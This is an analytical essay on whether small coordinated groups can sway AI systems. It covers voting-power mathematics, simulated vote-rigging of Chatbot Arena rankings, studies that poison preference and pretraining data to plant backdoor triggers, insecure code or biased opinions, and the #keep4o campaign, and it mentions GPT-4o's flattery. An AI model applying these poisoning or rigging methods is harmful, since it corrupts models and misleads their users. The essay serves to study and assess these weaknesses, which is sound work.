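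Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, analyzed the subject mathematically in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946). Felsenthal and Machover think the founding of the United Nations prompted this work, while *Penrose and the Indifferent Crowd* (Uzunova, 2021) argues that he was interested in much broader social questions than voting. Penrose imagined a "resolute" bloc whose members always vote together and an "indifferent" crowd in which each person votes yes or no independently, as if tossing a coin. He asked how often the bloc would be on the winning side.

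If a million people vote by coin toss, most of their votes cancel out, and one side typically leads by about 1,000 votes, the square root of the number of voters. A bloc of 2,000 people who all vote the same way, only 0.2 percent of the crowd's size, wins about 98 percent of the time, because it loses only if the crowd goes against it by more than twice that typical margin.

That figure slightly overstates the bloc's influence, because even a bloc with no influence would be on the winning side half the time. Felsenthal and Machover therefore distinguish winning from being decisive. A bloc is decisive if voting the other way would have changed the result. The bloc of 2,000 is decisive whenever the crowd's margin is under 2,000 in either direction, which happens about 95 percent of the time. In the remaining 5 percent, the crowd determines the result alone, and it agrees with the bloc half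 the time.

The typical margin grows only with the square root of the crowd, so the bloc can be a smaller fraction of a larger pool. If the crowd grows a hundredfold, the bloc has to grow only tenfold. The last column of this table shows what happens if the crowd leans slightly against the bloc instead of splitting evenly.

| Other voters | Bloc | Bloc's size relative to the others | Chance the bloc wins if the others split evenly | Chance it wins if the others lean 51 to 49 against it |
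|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 98% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 98% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% | 98% | almost none |

### When the others lean one way

A 51-to-49 lean is hard to notice in a small group. Among a million voters, it produces an expected lead of 20,000, and chance shifts that lead by only about 1,000. The bloc of 2,000 would almost certainly fail, and it would need about 22,000 members to win 98 percent of the time. Even a slight majority becomes hard to overturn in a large enough pool, because the lead grows in proportion to the number of voters while the effect of chance grows only with the square root of that number.

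Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested Penrose's assumption that people vote as if tossing coins against American and European elections, and rejected it. If voters tossed coins, elections in large districts would nearly always be extremely close in percentage terms, and they aren't. Under Penrose's assumption, one person's chance of deciding an election falls with the square root of the number of voters. Gelman and colleagues found that it falls roughly in proportion to the number itself, so each voter in a district with a hundred times as many voters has about a hundredth of the chance.

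In *On Penrose's Square-root Law*, Kirsch explains theoretically how the square-root rule can fail. The rule assumes that voters are independent. It breaks down if they strongly influence one another or share a bias, because their individual differences then no longer cancel out as coin tosses do.

Suppose instead that nobody knows in advance which way a crowd of a million will lean. Its support for the bloc's side averages 50 percent but is typically about five percentage points higher or lower. The typical margin is then 100,000 votes instead of 1,000, and the bloc of 2,000 wins about 51 percent of the time, barely more often than if it hadn't voted. To win 98 percent of the time, it would need about 200,000 votes, a fifth as many as the crowd casts. That fraction would be the same for a crowd of a hundred million.

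Ratings of AI answers probably include both kinds of contest. If one answer is plainly wrong and the other is right, most raters will agree, and a small bloc will have little effect. But developers often compare two versions of a model that differ only slightly, and users may split almost evenly between them. If users split because they hardly care, a bloc that decides the result does little harm. They may also split because half strongly want one thing and half the other, as they might over an answer about abortion. A bloc could then settle a question that matters a great deal to everybody else.

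Low turnout makes a clear majority easier to beat. Suppose a million users favor one answer by 60 to 40. If they all voted, the majority's lead would be about 200,000, and a bloc would need more votes than that to win. If only 1 percent of them voted, the lead would be about 2,000, and a bloc of 2,200 would almost always win. A large pool therefore protects a clear majority if its members vote, but it gives much less protection when opinion is nearly tied or few people rate the subject.

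### Turning votes into a ranking

Some public AI leaderboards have released their voting records, which makes it possible to test this arithmetic. The best known leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie. The site combines the votes into a ranking of models. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) that such rankings affect which models people use and which companies attract funding, so an unscrupulous company has a motive to cheat.

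The site scores models with a method that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, because most visitors see only a few of the models and can't pick an overall favorite. Each model gets a number for its strength, and its chance of beating another model is its strength divided by the sum of the two models' strengths. A model with a strength of 3 should beat a model with a strength of 1 in three votes out of four. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes, then converts them to a more convenient scale, where a lead of 100 points means the better model should win about 64 percent of the time. A lead of 7 points corresponds to the 51-to-49 split in the earlier example.

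Developers also use the Bradley–Terry method to train reward models, and the earlier calculation of how training exaggerates a 52-to-48 preference for flattery is based on it.

Because the software fits all the scores together, a vote can change the score of a model that wasn't in the comparison. Suppose model A has won half its contests with model B. If B then loses to model C, the software lowers B's score. A's score also falls a little, because an even record against B now counts for less.

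This dependence on other candidates is an old problem in the theory of elections. In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. Fleisig and colleagues draw on earlier work showing that the Bradley–Terry method, applied to the votes of many people with different tastes, in effect produces a Borda count. Both methods favor the candidate that people would on average prefer to the others.

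A few voters can change the winner of a points-based election by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 51 people rank three candidates B, A, C and 49 rank them A, B, C. B gets two points from each of its 51 supporters and one from each of the others, for a total of 151, and A gets 149. If three of A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B loses three points and A wins by 149 to 148, although 51 of the 100 voters still prefer B to A.

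Supporters of A can also add candidates. If they nominate someone whom A's voters rank between A and B, but whom B's voters rank last, A gains more points than B does. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that found people successfully using both tactics in Kiribati, which uses a Borda count in some elections. On an AI leaderboard, only those who can submit models can add candidates. In a simulation, adding ten copies of a well-chosen model raised another model by up to 15 places, though usually by one to seven.

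### How many votes change a ranking

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, added dishonest votes to a copy of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and recalculated the ranking. They report that a model's position can improve with hundreds of added votes, which would be a few hundredths of one percent of the total.

Larger gains took many more votes. In the more detailed results, a target that started in 92nd place rose five places with 5,000 added votes, ten with 20,000, and 22 with 50,000. These simulated voters voted on every comparison they saw, including those between two other models. When they voted only if the target appeared and abstained otherwise, the target rose one place with 5,000 votes and five with 20,000, because any one model appears in only a small fraction of comparisons.

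Min and colleagues also tested whether adding honest votes would dilute the dishonest ones. Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary users reduced the target's gain by only about one place on average. This small effect is not very surprising, because the pool already held well over a million honest votes and the new ones made it only slightly larger.

Fleisig and colleagues used a smaller set of more than 100,000 votes on 55 models. Many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes, or under 2 percent of the total. With up to 10,000 votes, or about 10 percent, one model rose 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose more than ten. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had already been in more comparisons, so each new vote changed their scores less.

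The smallest figure comes from Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. When they removed two of the 57,477 votes (about 0.003 percent) in another Chatbot Arena data set, the top two models, both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, changed places. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

Those two votes were very unusual because in each, the second-placed model lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have a large effect on a Bradley–Terry score. If a model has a 90% predicted chance of winning, a loss lowers its score about nine times as much as a win raises it.

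### Why the figures differ so much

To find the worst case, Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores to confirm the change. A bloc can't do this, because its members can't delete other people's votes or choose which models the site shows them. The result is therefore a better measure of how close the top two models were than of how many people a bloc would need.

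Near ties also occur in rankings that don't rely on online votes. Huang and colleagues applied the same test to the results of 109,892 professional basketball games, and removing 17 of them, or 0.016 percent, changed which team ranked first. The winners of those games were not in doubt, but the two best teams had very similar records.

MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions on which experts compared six models, was at the other extreme. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes, or 2.74 percent, to change the leader. They suggest that the experts and the careful questions made the ranking more robust. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because a version judged by a language model was also fairly robust, requiring the removal of 1.67 percent of its votes. The leader may also have been further ahead because there were only six models.

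Min and colleagues and Fleisig and colleagues both added dishonest votes, so their results are easier to compare. Min and colleagues raised a model five places with 5,000 votes, about 0.3 percent of their data, while Fleisig and colleagues needed up to 2 percent for a rise of two or three places. Part of the reason is probably that Min and colleagues' 129 models were more crowded together than Fleisig and colleagues' 55, so a small rise in score moved a model past more of the others. Min and colleagues' target, in 92nd place, was also easier to move than a model near the top would have been.

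Fleisig and colleagues found that the best predictor of how far dishonest votes could raise a model in the rankings was the number of other models no more than 50 points above it. Places gained are therefore a misleading measure of the votes' effect. One model may climb ten places by passing a cluster of models with nearly equal scores, while another gains more points without passing any.

They also tested whether a larger leaderboard is safer. When they varied the data from a quarter of its original size to double, the same percentage of dishonest votes produced about the same rise. So the number of dishonest votes needed grows in proportion to the pool, whereas in Penrose's model it grows only with the square root of the pool's size. The results differ because most models on a leaderboard have a roughly fixed lead over the next, like the crowd that leans 51 to 49, rather than being exactly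 tied.

A weakness of this test is that Fleisig and colleagues enlarged the data by drawing repeatedly from the same votes, which kept the gaps between models roughly the same. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, which makes each lead harder to overcome, but it also ranks about 300 models instead of 55, which makes the leads smaller. If the percentages carried over to this leaderboard, a gain of two or three places would take up to 100,000 votes. On the site's code and search leaderboards, which have about 100,000 votes each, the same gain would take up to 2,000 votes, which a hundred people could cast by voting 20 times each.

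All these attacks were simulated on past votes. Min and colleagues and Fleisig and colleagues deliberately kept dishonest votes off the live site, so neither group tested whether the site's defenses would have stopped them. Most of the results also assume that voters know which models they are judging, although the site hides the names. When Min and colleagues assumed that voters couldn't identify the models in half of the comparisons, 20,000 votes raised the target four to six places instead of ten. Members of a real bloc would also make mistakes or lose interest, so they would probably need more votes than the simulations suggest.

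### Honest votes on chosen questions

A group can also move a ranking without casting dishonest votes. Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each model did best compared with its rivals, then added copies of real votes in that language. The model Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th when they added votes on Hungarian questions. Some models moved after only 500 added votes. Sorting questions by features such as creativity or mathematics worked almost as well as sorting them by language.

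Part of this effect may be luck. Some languages had as few as 20 votes in the data, and a model can easily do well in 20 contests by chance. Copying those votes hundreds of times makes a lucky result look like a consistent strength. The gains tended to be larger where the favorable language had fewer votes, so new questions from real Hungarian speakers might not have helped Reka Core as much.

The method still makes manipulation hard to distinguish from participation. A company could pay people to ask questions in Hungarian because its model is good at Hungarian. Hungarian speakers could decide to vote more often because they want the ranking to reflect how well models serve them. Both groups could cast identical votes, and every vote could be an honest judgment of the two answers.

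## Can a few coordinated raters change what a model says?

Preference training uses votes to change a model's answers, whereas a dishonest vote on a leaderboard can change only the model's rank. Several research groups have tested how much manipulated votes can change a model's behavior by training small models on data that included poisoned examples, which are supplied to make a model behave against its developer's wishes. The results depend heavily on what the attacker controls. Someone who can write the answers that people supposedly preferred has much more influence than someone who can only ask questions and vote on the replies.

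### Attackers who write the training data

Developers who don't want to pay for their own ratings often use public collections of preference pairs. Each pair has a question, two answers, and a mark showing which answer somebody preferred. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) examined what happens if an attacker adds pairs to such a collection to make a model praise or criticize a chosen target more often. They tested six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. They added 2,000 pairs to a collection of about 44,000 and 3,500 to another of 349,000, which is between 1 and 5 percent of each collection.

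They then trained reward models on the altered data. With the smaller collection, a reward model trained on clean data scored the planted answers above the original good ones only 22 percent of the time, while one trained on the poisoned data did so 88 percent of the time. The poisoned model still judged ordinary pairs as accurately as the clean one, so a developer who tested it only on those would not have noticed the poisoning. With the larger collection the rise was smaller, from 65 to 90 percent, because even the clean model tended to score the planted answers higher. A language model had written them, and they may have been more polished than the originals, which came from Reddit.

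In the last step, a chatbot wrote 32 answers to each question, the reward model picked the best, and the chatbot trained on the picks. In most of the experiments, one round doubled how often the chatbot mentioned the target in the desired tone. The reward model was not the only cause, because the chatbot had also learned to copy some of the planted answers at an earlier stage. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that using separate data for the two stages weakened the attack.

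The Reddit collection used the site's up-votes and down-votes to decide which answers people preferred. A group that coordinated its votes on Reddit could therefore alter a model's training data without ever using the model. Baumgärtner and colleagues did not test this, since they added finished preference pairs instead of votes.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared 22 models in *PoisonBench*. They poisoned 3 percent of a feedback dataset to make a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever a question ended with a certain short sentence, called a trigger. Averaged over the four targets, the rate of mentions rose by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by about 82 points in the most vulnerable.

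Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the rise was 31 points for the model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 78 points with 14 billion, and 54 points with 32 billion. In the Llama 2 family, the smaller model was more vulnerable. Results also varied within a single model; the smaller Llama 2 mentioned Trump 96 points more often but Tesla only 4 points more often. Because results varied so much, an experiment on one model is weak evidence of how many poisoned examples another would need.

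### Attackers who can only ask and vote

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker only an ordinary user's powers. The attacker can't write the chatbot's answers, but can lead it to state a falsehood some of the time and vote for the answer when it does. If the company trains on those votes, the chatbot may later repeat the falsehood to other users.

The study used two freely available models with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and its main results come from one of them, Zephyr. A typical training set had 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from a public collection used to represent ordinary users' feedback, although a language model had supplied the ratings. The main training method, KTO, trains the model directly on up or down votes on single answers, without a separate reward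 model.

One of the falsehoods concerned the "wag", an invented animal that supposedly lives in the African jungle. Before the training, Zephyr chose the false statement over a correct one 5 percent of the time. Afterward it did so 51 percent of the time, or 65 percent when the poisoned conversations also included the question about the animal. The table gives the results after training on 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000.

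| What the attacker wanted | How often the model chose it from supplied answers | How often the model wrote it unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about an invented animal | 51–65%, up from 5% | Rarely |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Rarely |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

The experiment also tested whether ordinary training data would dilute the effect of false news, such as a report of a sudden crash in share prices. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when the training data contained no poisoned examples.

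These figures are less alarming than they look, because a model that picked at random between two statements would choose the false one half the time. The 51 percent for the invented animal may reflect guessing rather than a claim the model learned in training. Guessing can't so easily explain the 73 or 81 percent for false news. Even so, people seldom ask a chatbot to choose between two statements.

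When the researchers asked what a wag was, the model answered from what it had learned before the attack. The same happened with the false news. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples and poisoned up to 40 percent of them, without success. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the model gave the false answer 16 percent of the time. They expect that still more poisoned feedback would override the model's earlier knowledge. But half of the training data is far more than most organized blocs could supply.

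The number of poisoned examples alone does not explain the weak result. In a separate test, Hillel and colleagues put the false statements directly into the training data as preferred answers, again making up a tenth of 2,000 examples. The model then wrote the falsehood in 93 percent of its open-ended answers. An attacker who can only vote on the model's answers in contrived conversations needs the effect to carry over to normal ones, and for invented facts it mostly didn't.

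The effect did carry over for insecure code. In 60 percent of its solutions, the model left out a check that protects a program's connection to a website. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this was easier because the model could already write the code both ways, so the votes only had to change which version it wrote more often. A claim about the wag had to overcome the model's tendency to say that no such animal exists. If they are right, a bloc would find it easier to strengthen a habit that a model already has, such as recommending a well-known brand, than to teach it a new fact.

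### Preferring an answer without writing it

Hillel and colleagues repeated the wag experiment with another common training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same question. The false claim appeared in 11 percent of multiple-choice answers and 5 percent of open-ended ones. Eleven percent is far below the first method's 51 or 65 percent, though they describe the two methods' results as comparable. Since they changed only the training method, a bloc's success may depend on a technical choice that its members can't see.

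Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. Their study is mainly about poisoning benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and its attacker writes the training data. In one experiment, they used DPO with 10 percent of the preference pairs poisoned to make two models speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up. Before training, the models gave the negative answer a higher probability than the neutral one in only 6.5 and 1.3 percent of the poisoned pairs. After training, the figures were 98.7 and 99.6 percent.

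The models had learned the preference almost perfectly, but their answers reflected it much less. When they answered new questions about AI, only 30 percent of one model's answers and 7 percent of the other's were negative, up from 1 percent for both. Wu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so another run might give somewhat different percentages, but the gap between what the models learned and how they answered is too large to be explained by that variation.

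They think the reason may be that DPO trains a model on the relative probabilities of two answers. Suppose the negative answer to a question starts with a probability of one in a million and the neutral answer with ten in a million. (Any particular long answer is very unlikely because there are so many ways to word it.) Training could reduce the neutral answer to one in ten million and leave the negative one unchanged. The model would then be ten times as likely to give the negative answer as the neutral one, but it would still almost always write something else.

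However, a company can't rely on DPO for protection, because Fu and colleagues also used it and some of their models mentioned the planted name most of the time. Their attack was easier, since the models only had to insert a name after a trigger rather than take a negative view throughout an answer.

### Why honest ratings may not push back

Every rating of a film changes the same number, its average score. A language model has billions of parameters, and a vote on a recipe has little effect on what it says about an invented animal. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is why dilution failed in their false-news test. They hypothesize that the poisoned examples all pushed the model in one direction, while most of the ordinary examples pushed it in unrelated directions and did not cancel them, but they did not measure these pushes.

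A toy calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose each training example moves a model by one step, and 100 poisoned examples all move it east. If 10,000 ordinary examples each move it east or west at random, their combined movement is typically about 100 steps (the square root of their number, as with Penrose's coin-tossers), which is enough to cancel the bloc's effect or double it. But if each ordinary example moves the model in a random direction in a space with a million dimensions, their combined movement east or west is typically only about a tenth of a step, which barely changes the bloc's 100 steps.

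Real ratings are not random, and they counteract the bloc's when they concern the same subject. If thousands of people ask about share prices and vote down a false report of a crash, their votes directly oppose the bloc's. Nobody outside the bloc asks about wags, so that subject is as unprotected as the small town's restaurants in the earlier example.

The way a company selects its training data also matters. In these experiments, every poisoned example went into training. Suppose instead that a company collects a million ratings and trains on a random 10,000 of them. If a bloc submitted 100 of the million, on average only one would end up in the training data. Adding honest ratings to the pool, even on other subjects, would then protect the model because the company would be less likely to select the bloc's ratings.

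### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The clearest evidence that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share comes from the stage before preference training, when developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

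The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size and failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. If the attack had required a fixed share of the training text, attacking the largest model would have taken thousands of documents.

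Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training. They taught a version of Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5, using the OpenAI service that lets customers fine-tune their own copies of a model.

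This is compatible with Fu and colleagues' finding that attacks grew stronger in a regular way as the poisoned share rose, because in a collection of fixed size, a larger share is also a larger number. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies had not varied the amount of clean data, so those studies could not separate the effect of share from the effect of number.

The finding may not hold for votes. The attacker in these experiments wrote whole documents or answers, which a rater can't do. The trigger phrase also didn't appear in ordinary text, so almost nothing in the clean data counteracted it. A bloc that wanted a model to favor a political candidate in every conversation would have to compete with everything else in the training data about that candidate.

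A planted trigger may not last. In one test, further training on clean text gradually weakened it, and Souly and colleagues did not check whether their triggers would survive a commercial model's safety training. Producing gibberish is also a simple behavior, and they leave open whether more complicated behavior would take more documents.

An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) checks whether text that outsiders inject into web pages survives when developers collect and filter those pages. A crowd could try to influence a model this way by posting the same message on many sites, without rating any answers.

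### A group's size and the rarity of its signal

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) developed a theory that helps explain why a small group can sometimes succeed. They had in mind workers who want better treatment from an online platform, not saboteurs. In their model, a company trains a program to label items, such as by assigning skills to résumés. Group members all put the same distinctive signal into their own items and attach the same label to them. The group succeeds if the trained program then gives that label to other items that carry the signal.

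For a company that learns perfectly from its data, *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review that Hardt co-wrote, states the result as

*S* ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ

Here α is the group's share of all the data, and ξ is the share of everybody else's data that already contains the signal. *S* is the probability that the program gives the group's label to a new item after someone adds the signal to it.

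Suppose the group supplies 10,000 of a million items, or 1 percent. If the signal appears in 0.1 percent of the other 990,000, then 990 ordinary items contain it. Even if all of these have a different label, they can offset at most 990 of the group's items, so the group is guaranteed at least 90.1 percent success. If the signal appears in 1 percent of ordinary items, or 9,900, the guarantee falls to 1 percent.

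The group may do much better than the guarantee if many ordinary items with the signal already have the label it wants. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), which extends the theory to data sets of limited size, shows that outsiders obstruct the group most when other labels are much more common than the wanted one among ordinary items with the signal.

To guarantee 90 percent success, the group must supply ten times as many items with the signal as everyone else does. The number of items without the signal doesn't matter. If nobody else uses the signal, the formula guarantees success to a group of any size, which fits Souly and colleagues' finding that more clean text did not help. But real programs don't learn perfectly and need a minimum number of examples, which may be why 250 documents succeeded and 100 failed.

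Hardt and colleagues also tested the theory by training a language model to predict people's skills from résumés on a freelancing platform. When the group could change both the text and the labels, it succeeded with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. When it could change only the text, it needed about a tenth of the résumés that already had the target skill, or between 1 and 5 percent of the total. Even then, the model reliably listed the skill among its predictions but didn't reliably rank it first.

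A reward model resembles the program in this theory, with users' approval as the label. Raters supply that label when they vote, which gives them part of the power that made the résumé attack so effective. But they can't insert a signal into the answers, so they depend on the model to write an answer they want to promote.

A bloc might want a chatbot to recommend an obscure company. If other people have rated only 50 answers that mention the company, the formula suggests that 500 votes would give the bloc a 90 percent guarantee. For a famous company with 50,000 such ratings, the bloc would need 500,000 votes. In either case, the bloc would have captured only the reward model, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn a preference without often acting on it.

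Several groups may also try to influence the same system. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) shows that each group's guarantee depends on the sizes of all the groups and how closely their goals align. Groups that attach opposite labels to the same signal obstruct each other, much as Madison expected debtors and creditors to do. But a group with a rare signal may have no rivals, because nobody else cares about its subject.

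### One person or a hundred

Hardt and colleagues assume that each person supplies too little of the data to change the outcome alone, while Hillel and colleagues warn that a single user could change a model for everyone. The two views are compatible because a hundred votes can come from a hundred people or from one person who votes a hundred times. When one person casts many votes, as with sock puppets, Madison's difficulty-of-concert premise offers no protection. It matters only if the company limits how much one person can contribute.

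An attack that needs many people also faces the problem Olson described, in which people benefit from a group's success without helping. Hardt and colleagues put this in a simple formula. Let *S* now stand for the benefit that members get from the group's success, measured from 0 to 1. Joining costs each of them *c*, and people who stay out still get a fraction γ of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile if *S* − *c* is greater than γ*S*, or

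*S* > *c*/(1 − γ)

If *c* is 0.1 and outsiders get half the benefit (γ = 0.5), people should join once *S* exceeds 0.2. If outsiders get 95 percent of it, *S* would have to exceed 2, which is impossible. Changes to a shared chatbot reach members and non-members, so γ will be close to 1 for most aims. A secret trigger is an exception because it benefits only the people who know it. The threshold for *S* also falls when joining takes one click, because *c* is then tiny.

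### What nobody in these studies tried

None of these studies recruited a real crowd to rate answers on a commercial chatbot, let the company filter the ratings as usual, and checked whether retraining changed the model. Hillel and colleagues assigned votes by computer, so every poisoned vote supported the attack. A real bloc could not ensure that all its members voted that way.

Companies may also have defenses that these experiments lacked. Hillel and colleagues could not evaluate the private safeguards of commercial systems, though they contacted major AI companies about the weakness. A company such as OpenAI, which combines users' ratings with other reward signals, might give the ratings too little weight for a bloc to have much effect, or it might discard the bloc's votes. A hundred votes that worked among 10,000 might also have no effect among many millions, particularly if the company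 trains on only a sample.

A real crowd would also have some advantages over the experimenters, who chose a few subjects in advance and trained each model once. A crowd could try hundreds of subjects, notice which answers changed after an update, and concentrate on those subjects before the next update. An AI company could measure the net effect by asking volunteers to try to capture a private copy of its chatbot with its normal filters on.

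## Have organized users already steered AI products?

In August 2025, ChatGPT users got OpenAI to reverse its decision to drop GPT-4o, the model that had become notorious for flattery that spring. They succeeded within days by protesting publicly under the hashtag #keep4o rather than by rating answers. Six months later, OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT despite a louder protest.

### How users won GPT-4o back and lost it again

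On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, and many people had built their work around it or come to think of it as a friend.

Complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. One post accusing OpenAI of a bait-and-switch received 10,000 upvotes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users and admitted that removing it so suddenly had been a mistake. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, recalls that OpenAI said it would watch how many people used the model when deciding how long to keep it.

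The dispute resumed in late September, when users noticed that ChatGPT sometimes answered with a different model from the one they had picked. The head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. This looked like a second removal to people who valued GPT-4o for those conversations.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement demanded that the company restore the model, apologize, and publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that others could run it. The movement said its members would begin a "Global Cancellation Strike" on the day of the retirement if OpenAI refused. When Altman appeared on a live podcast that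 month, viewers posted thousands of messages about GPT-4o in the show's chat.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the planned date. Shortly afterward, a petition to bring the model back had 21,900 signatures, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that programmers could still use the model through the company's paid developer interface. Some users had already begun building their own versions that way.

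### Who took part

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English posts on X that used the campaign's hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025. They came from only 381 accounts, and the ten busiest accounts wrote 28 percent of them. More than half of the accounts posted once.

Two people read every post and labeled its content. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some did both. Users who missed a companion and users who missed a work tool had different complaints, but they could use the same hashtag to make the same demand.

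Lai also tested whether people who felt coerced were more likely to talk about rights. Among posts with little or no language about losing a choice, 14.9 percent made claims about rights, consent or users' say in decisions. Among posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6 percent did, but that group had only 31 posts, 16 of which made such claims, and Lai treats the figure as suggestive.

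Lai's study compares the words in some protesters' posts with the words in others'. Everybody in the sample had already used the hashtag, so the study can't show what made people join. The movement's press release still cited it as proof that a user whose choice is violated is twice as likely to join the resistance.

A much larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* by the independent researcher Wu (2026), followed in August 2026. Wu gathered 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, dated August 2025 to March 2026, from 6,270 accounts, or about ten posts each. Wu defined a set of themes and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model the protesters wanted back, sort the posts.

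About 11 percent of the posts that were clear enough to sort dealt mainly with collective action, such as circulating petitions and keeping the issue visible. Only 2.3 percent dealt mainly with alternatives to GPT-4o. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46 percent wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42 percent wanted access to GPT-4o. These percentages are provisional because a model sorted the posts by theme and demand, and Wu had not yet checked the results against human judgment. The number of accounts and the dates of the posts do not depend on that sorting.

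A few thousand accounts kept a campaign going across dozens of languages for eight months, with bursts of activity whenever OpenAI changed something. Madison's difficulty-of-concert premise implies that they should have had much more trouble coordinating. These people had never met and lived all over the world, but they could find each other and see roughly how many there were by searching for one hashtag.

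### Why the same campaign won and then failed

The amount of protest can't explain the difference. Wu found that posting peaked around the February 2026 retirement, when the campaign lost.

A better explanation is that OpenAI knew more in January than it had in August. In August it had just taken away a model that people had been using by default, and it could not tell how many customers would leave. Restoring GPT-4o was an easy way to avoid finding out. By January it had months of usage data with which to measure the group's strength, and it found that strength to be small.

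The movement called the 0.1 percent figure a manufactured statistic. OpenAI had divided by all its users, most of whom had free accounts and could not choose GPT-4o. The objection is partly fair. If one user in twenty had a paid account, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose the model. OpenAI had also made a newer model the default and sometimes switched people away from GPT-4o, which would tend to reduce its use. Still, even 2 percent is a small minority. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that OpenAI's figure could mean about 100,000 people a day. That is enough people to flood a podcast's chat, but losing all of them would hardly have affected ChatGPT's total number of users.

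OpenAI had also met some of the protesters' demands. It wrote that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier style and adjust the warmth of the answers. Users who had only wanted a warmer chatbot then had less reason to protest. Those who remained probably wanted GPT-4o itself, which no new setting could give them. For one user in Lai's sample, a companion called Rui was "not Rui" without GPT-4o.

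The complaint about surprise was also weaker than before, because OpenAI gave two weeks' notice. Protesters replied that Altman had promised plenty of notice. Two weeks is short for someone who depends on a model at work, and Platformer had argued in August that users should get several months.

OpenAI may have had other reasons to retire GPT-4o. Its announcement did not mention safety, but the model's flattery had already embarrassed the company. In November, a member of its technical staff wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. With only two episodes to compare, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each reason mattered.

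The campaign may have had its most lasting effect on the newer models. If OpenAI's account is accurate, complaints from a small group of customers changed the personality of products that hundreds of millions of people use. But the company has an interest in appearing responsive, and it gave no details of what it would otherwise have built. Campaigners thought GPT-5.1 was colder than GPT-4o. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, about four months after releasing it.

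### Why nobody needed the thumbs-down button

The campaign's known tactics were posts, petitions, letters, messages to a podcast and threats to cancel subscriptions. None of these required rating an answer. In defining collective action, Wu mentions petitions, community action and efforts to attract attention, but not voting down GPT-5's answers. Some members may have voted answers down anyway, alone or by private agreement, and only OpenAI would have seen it.

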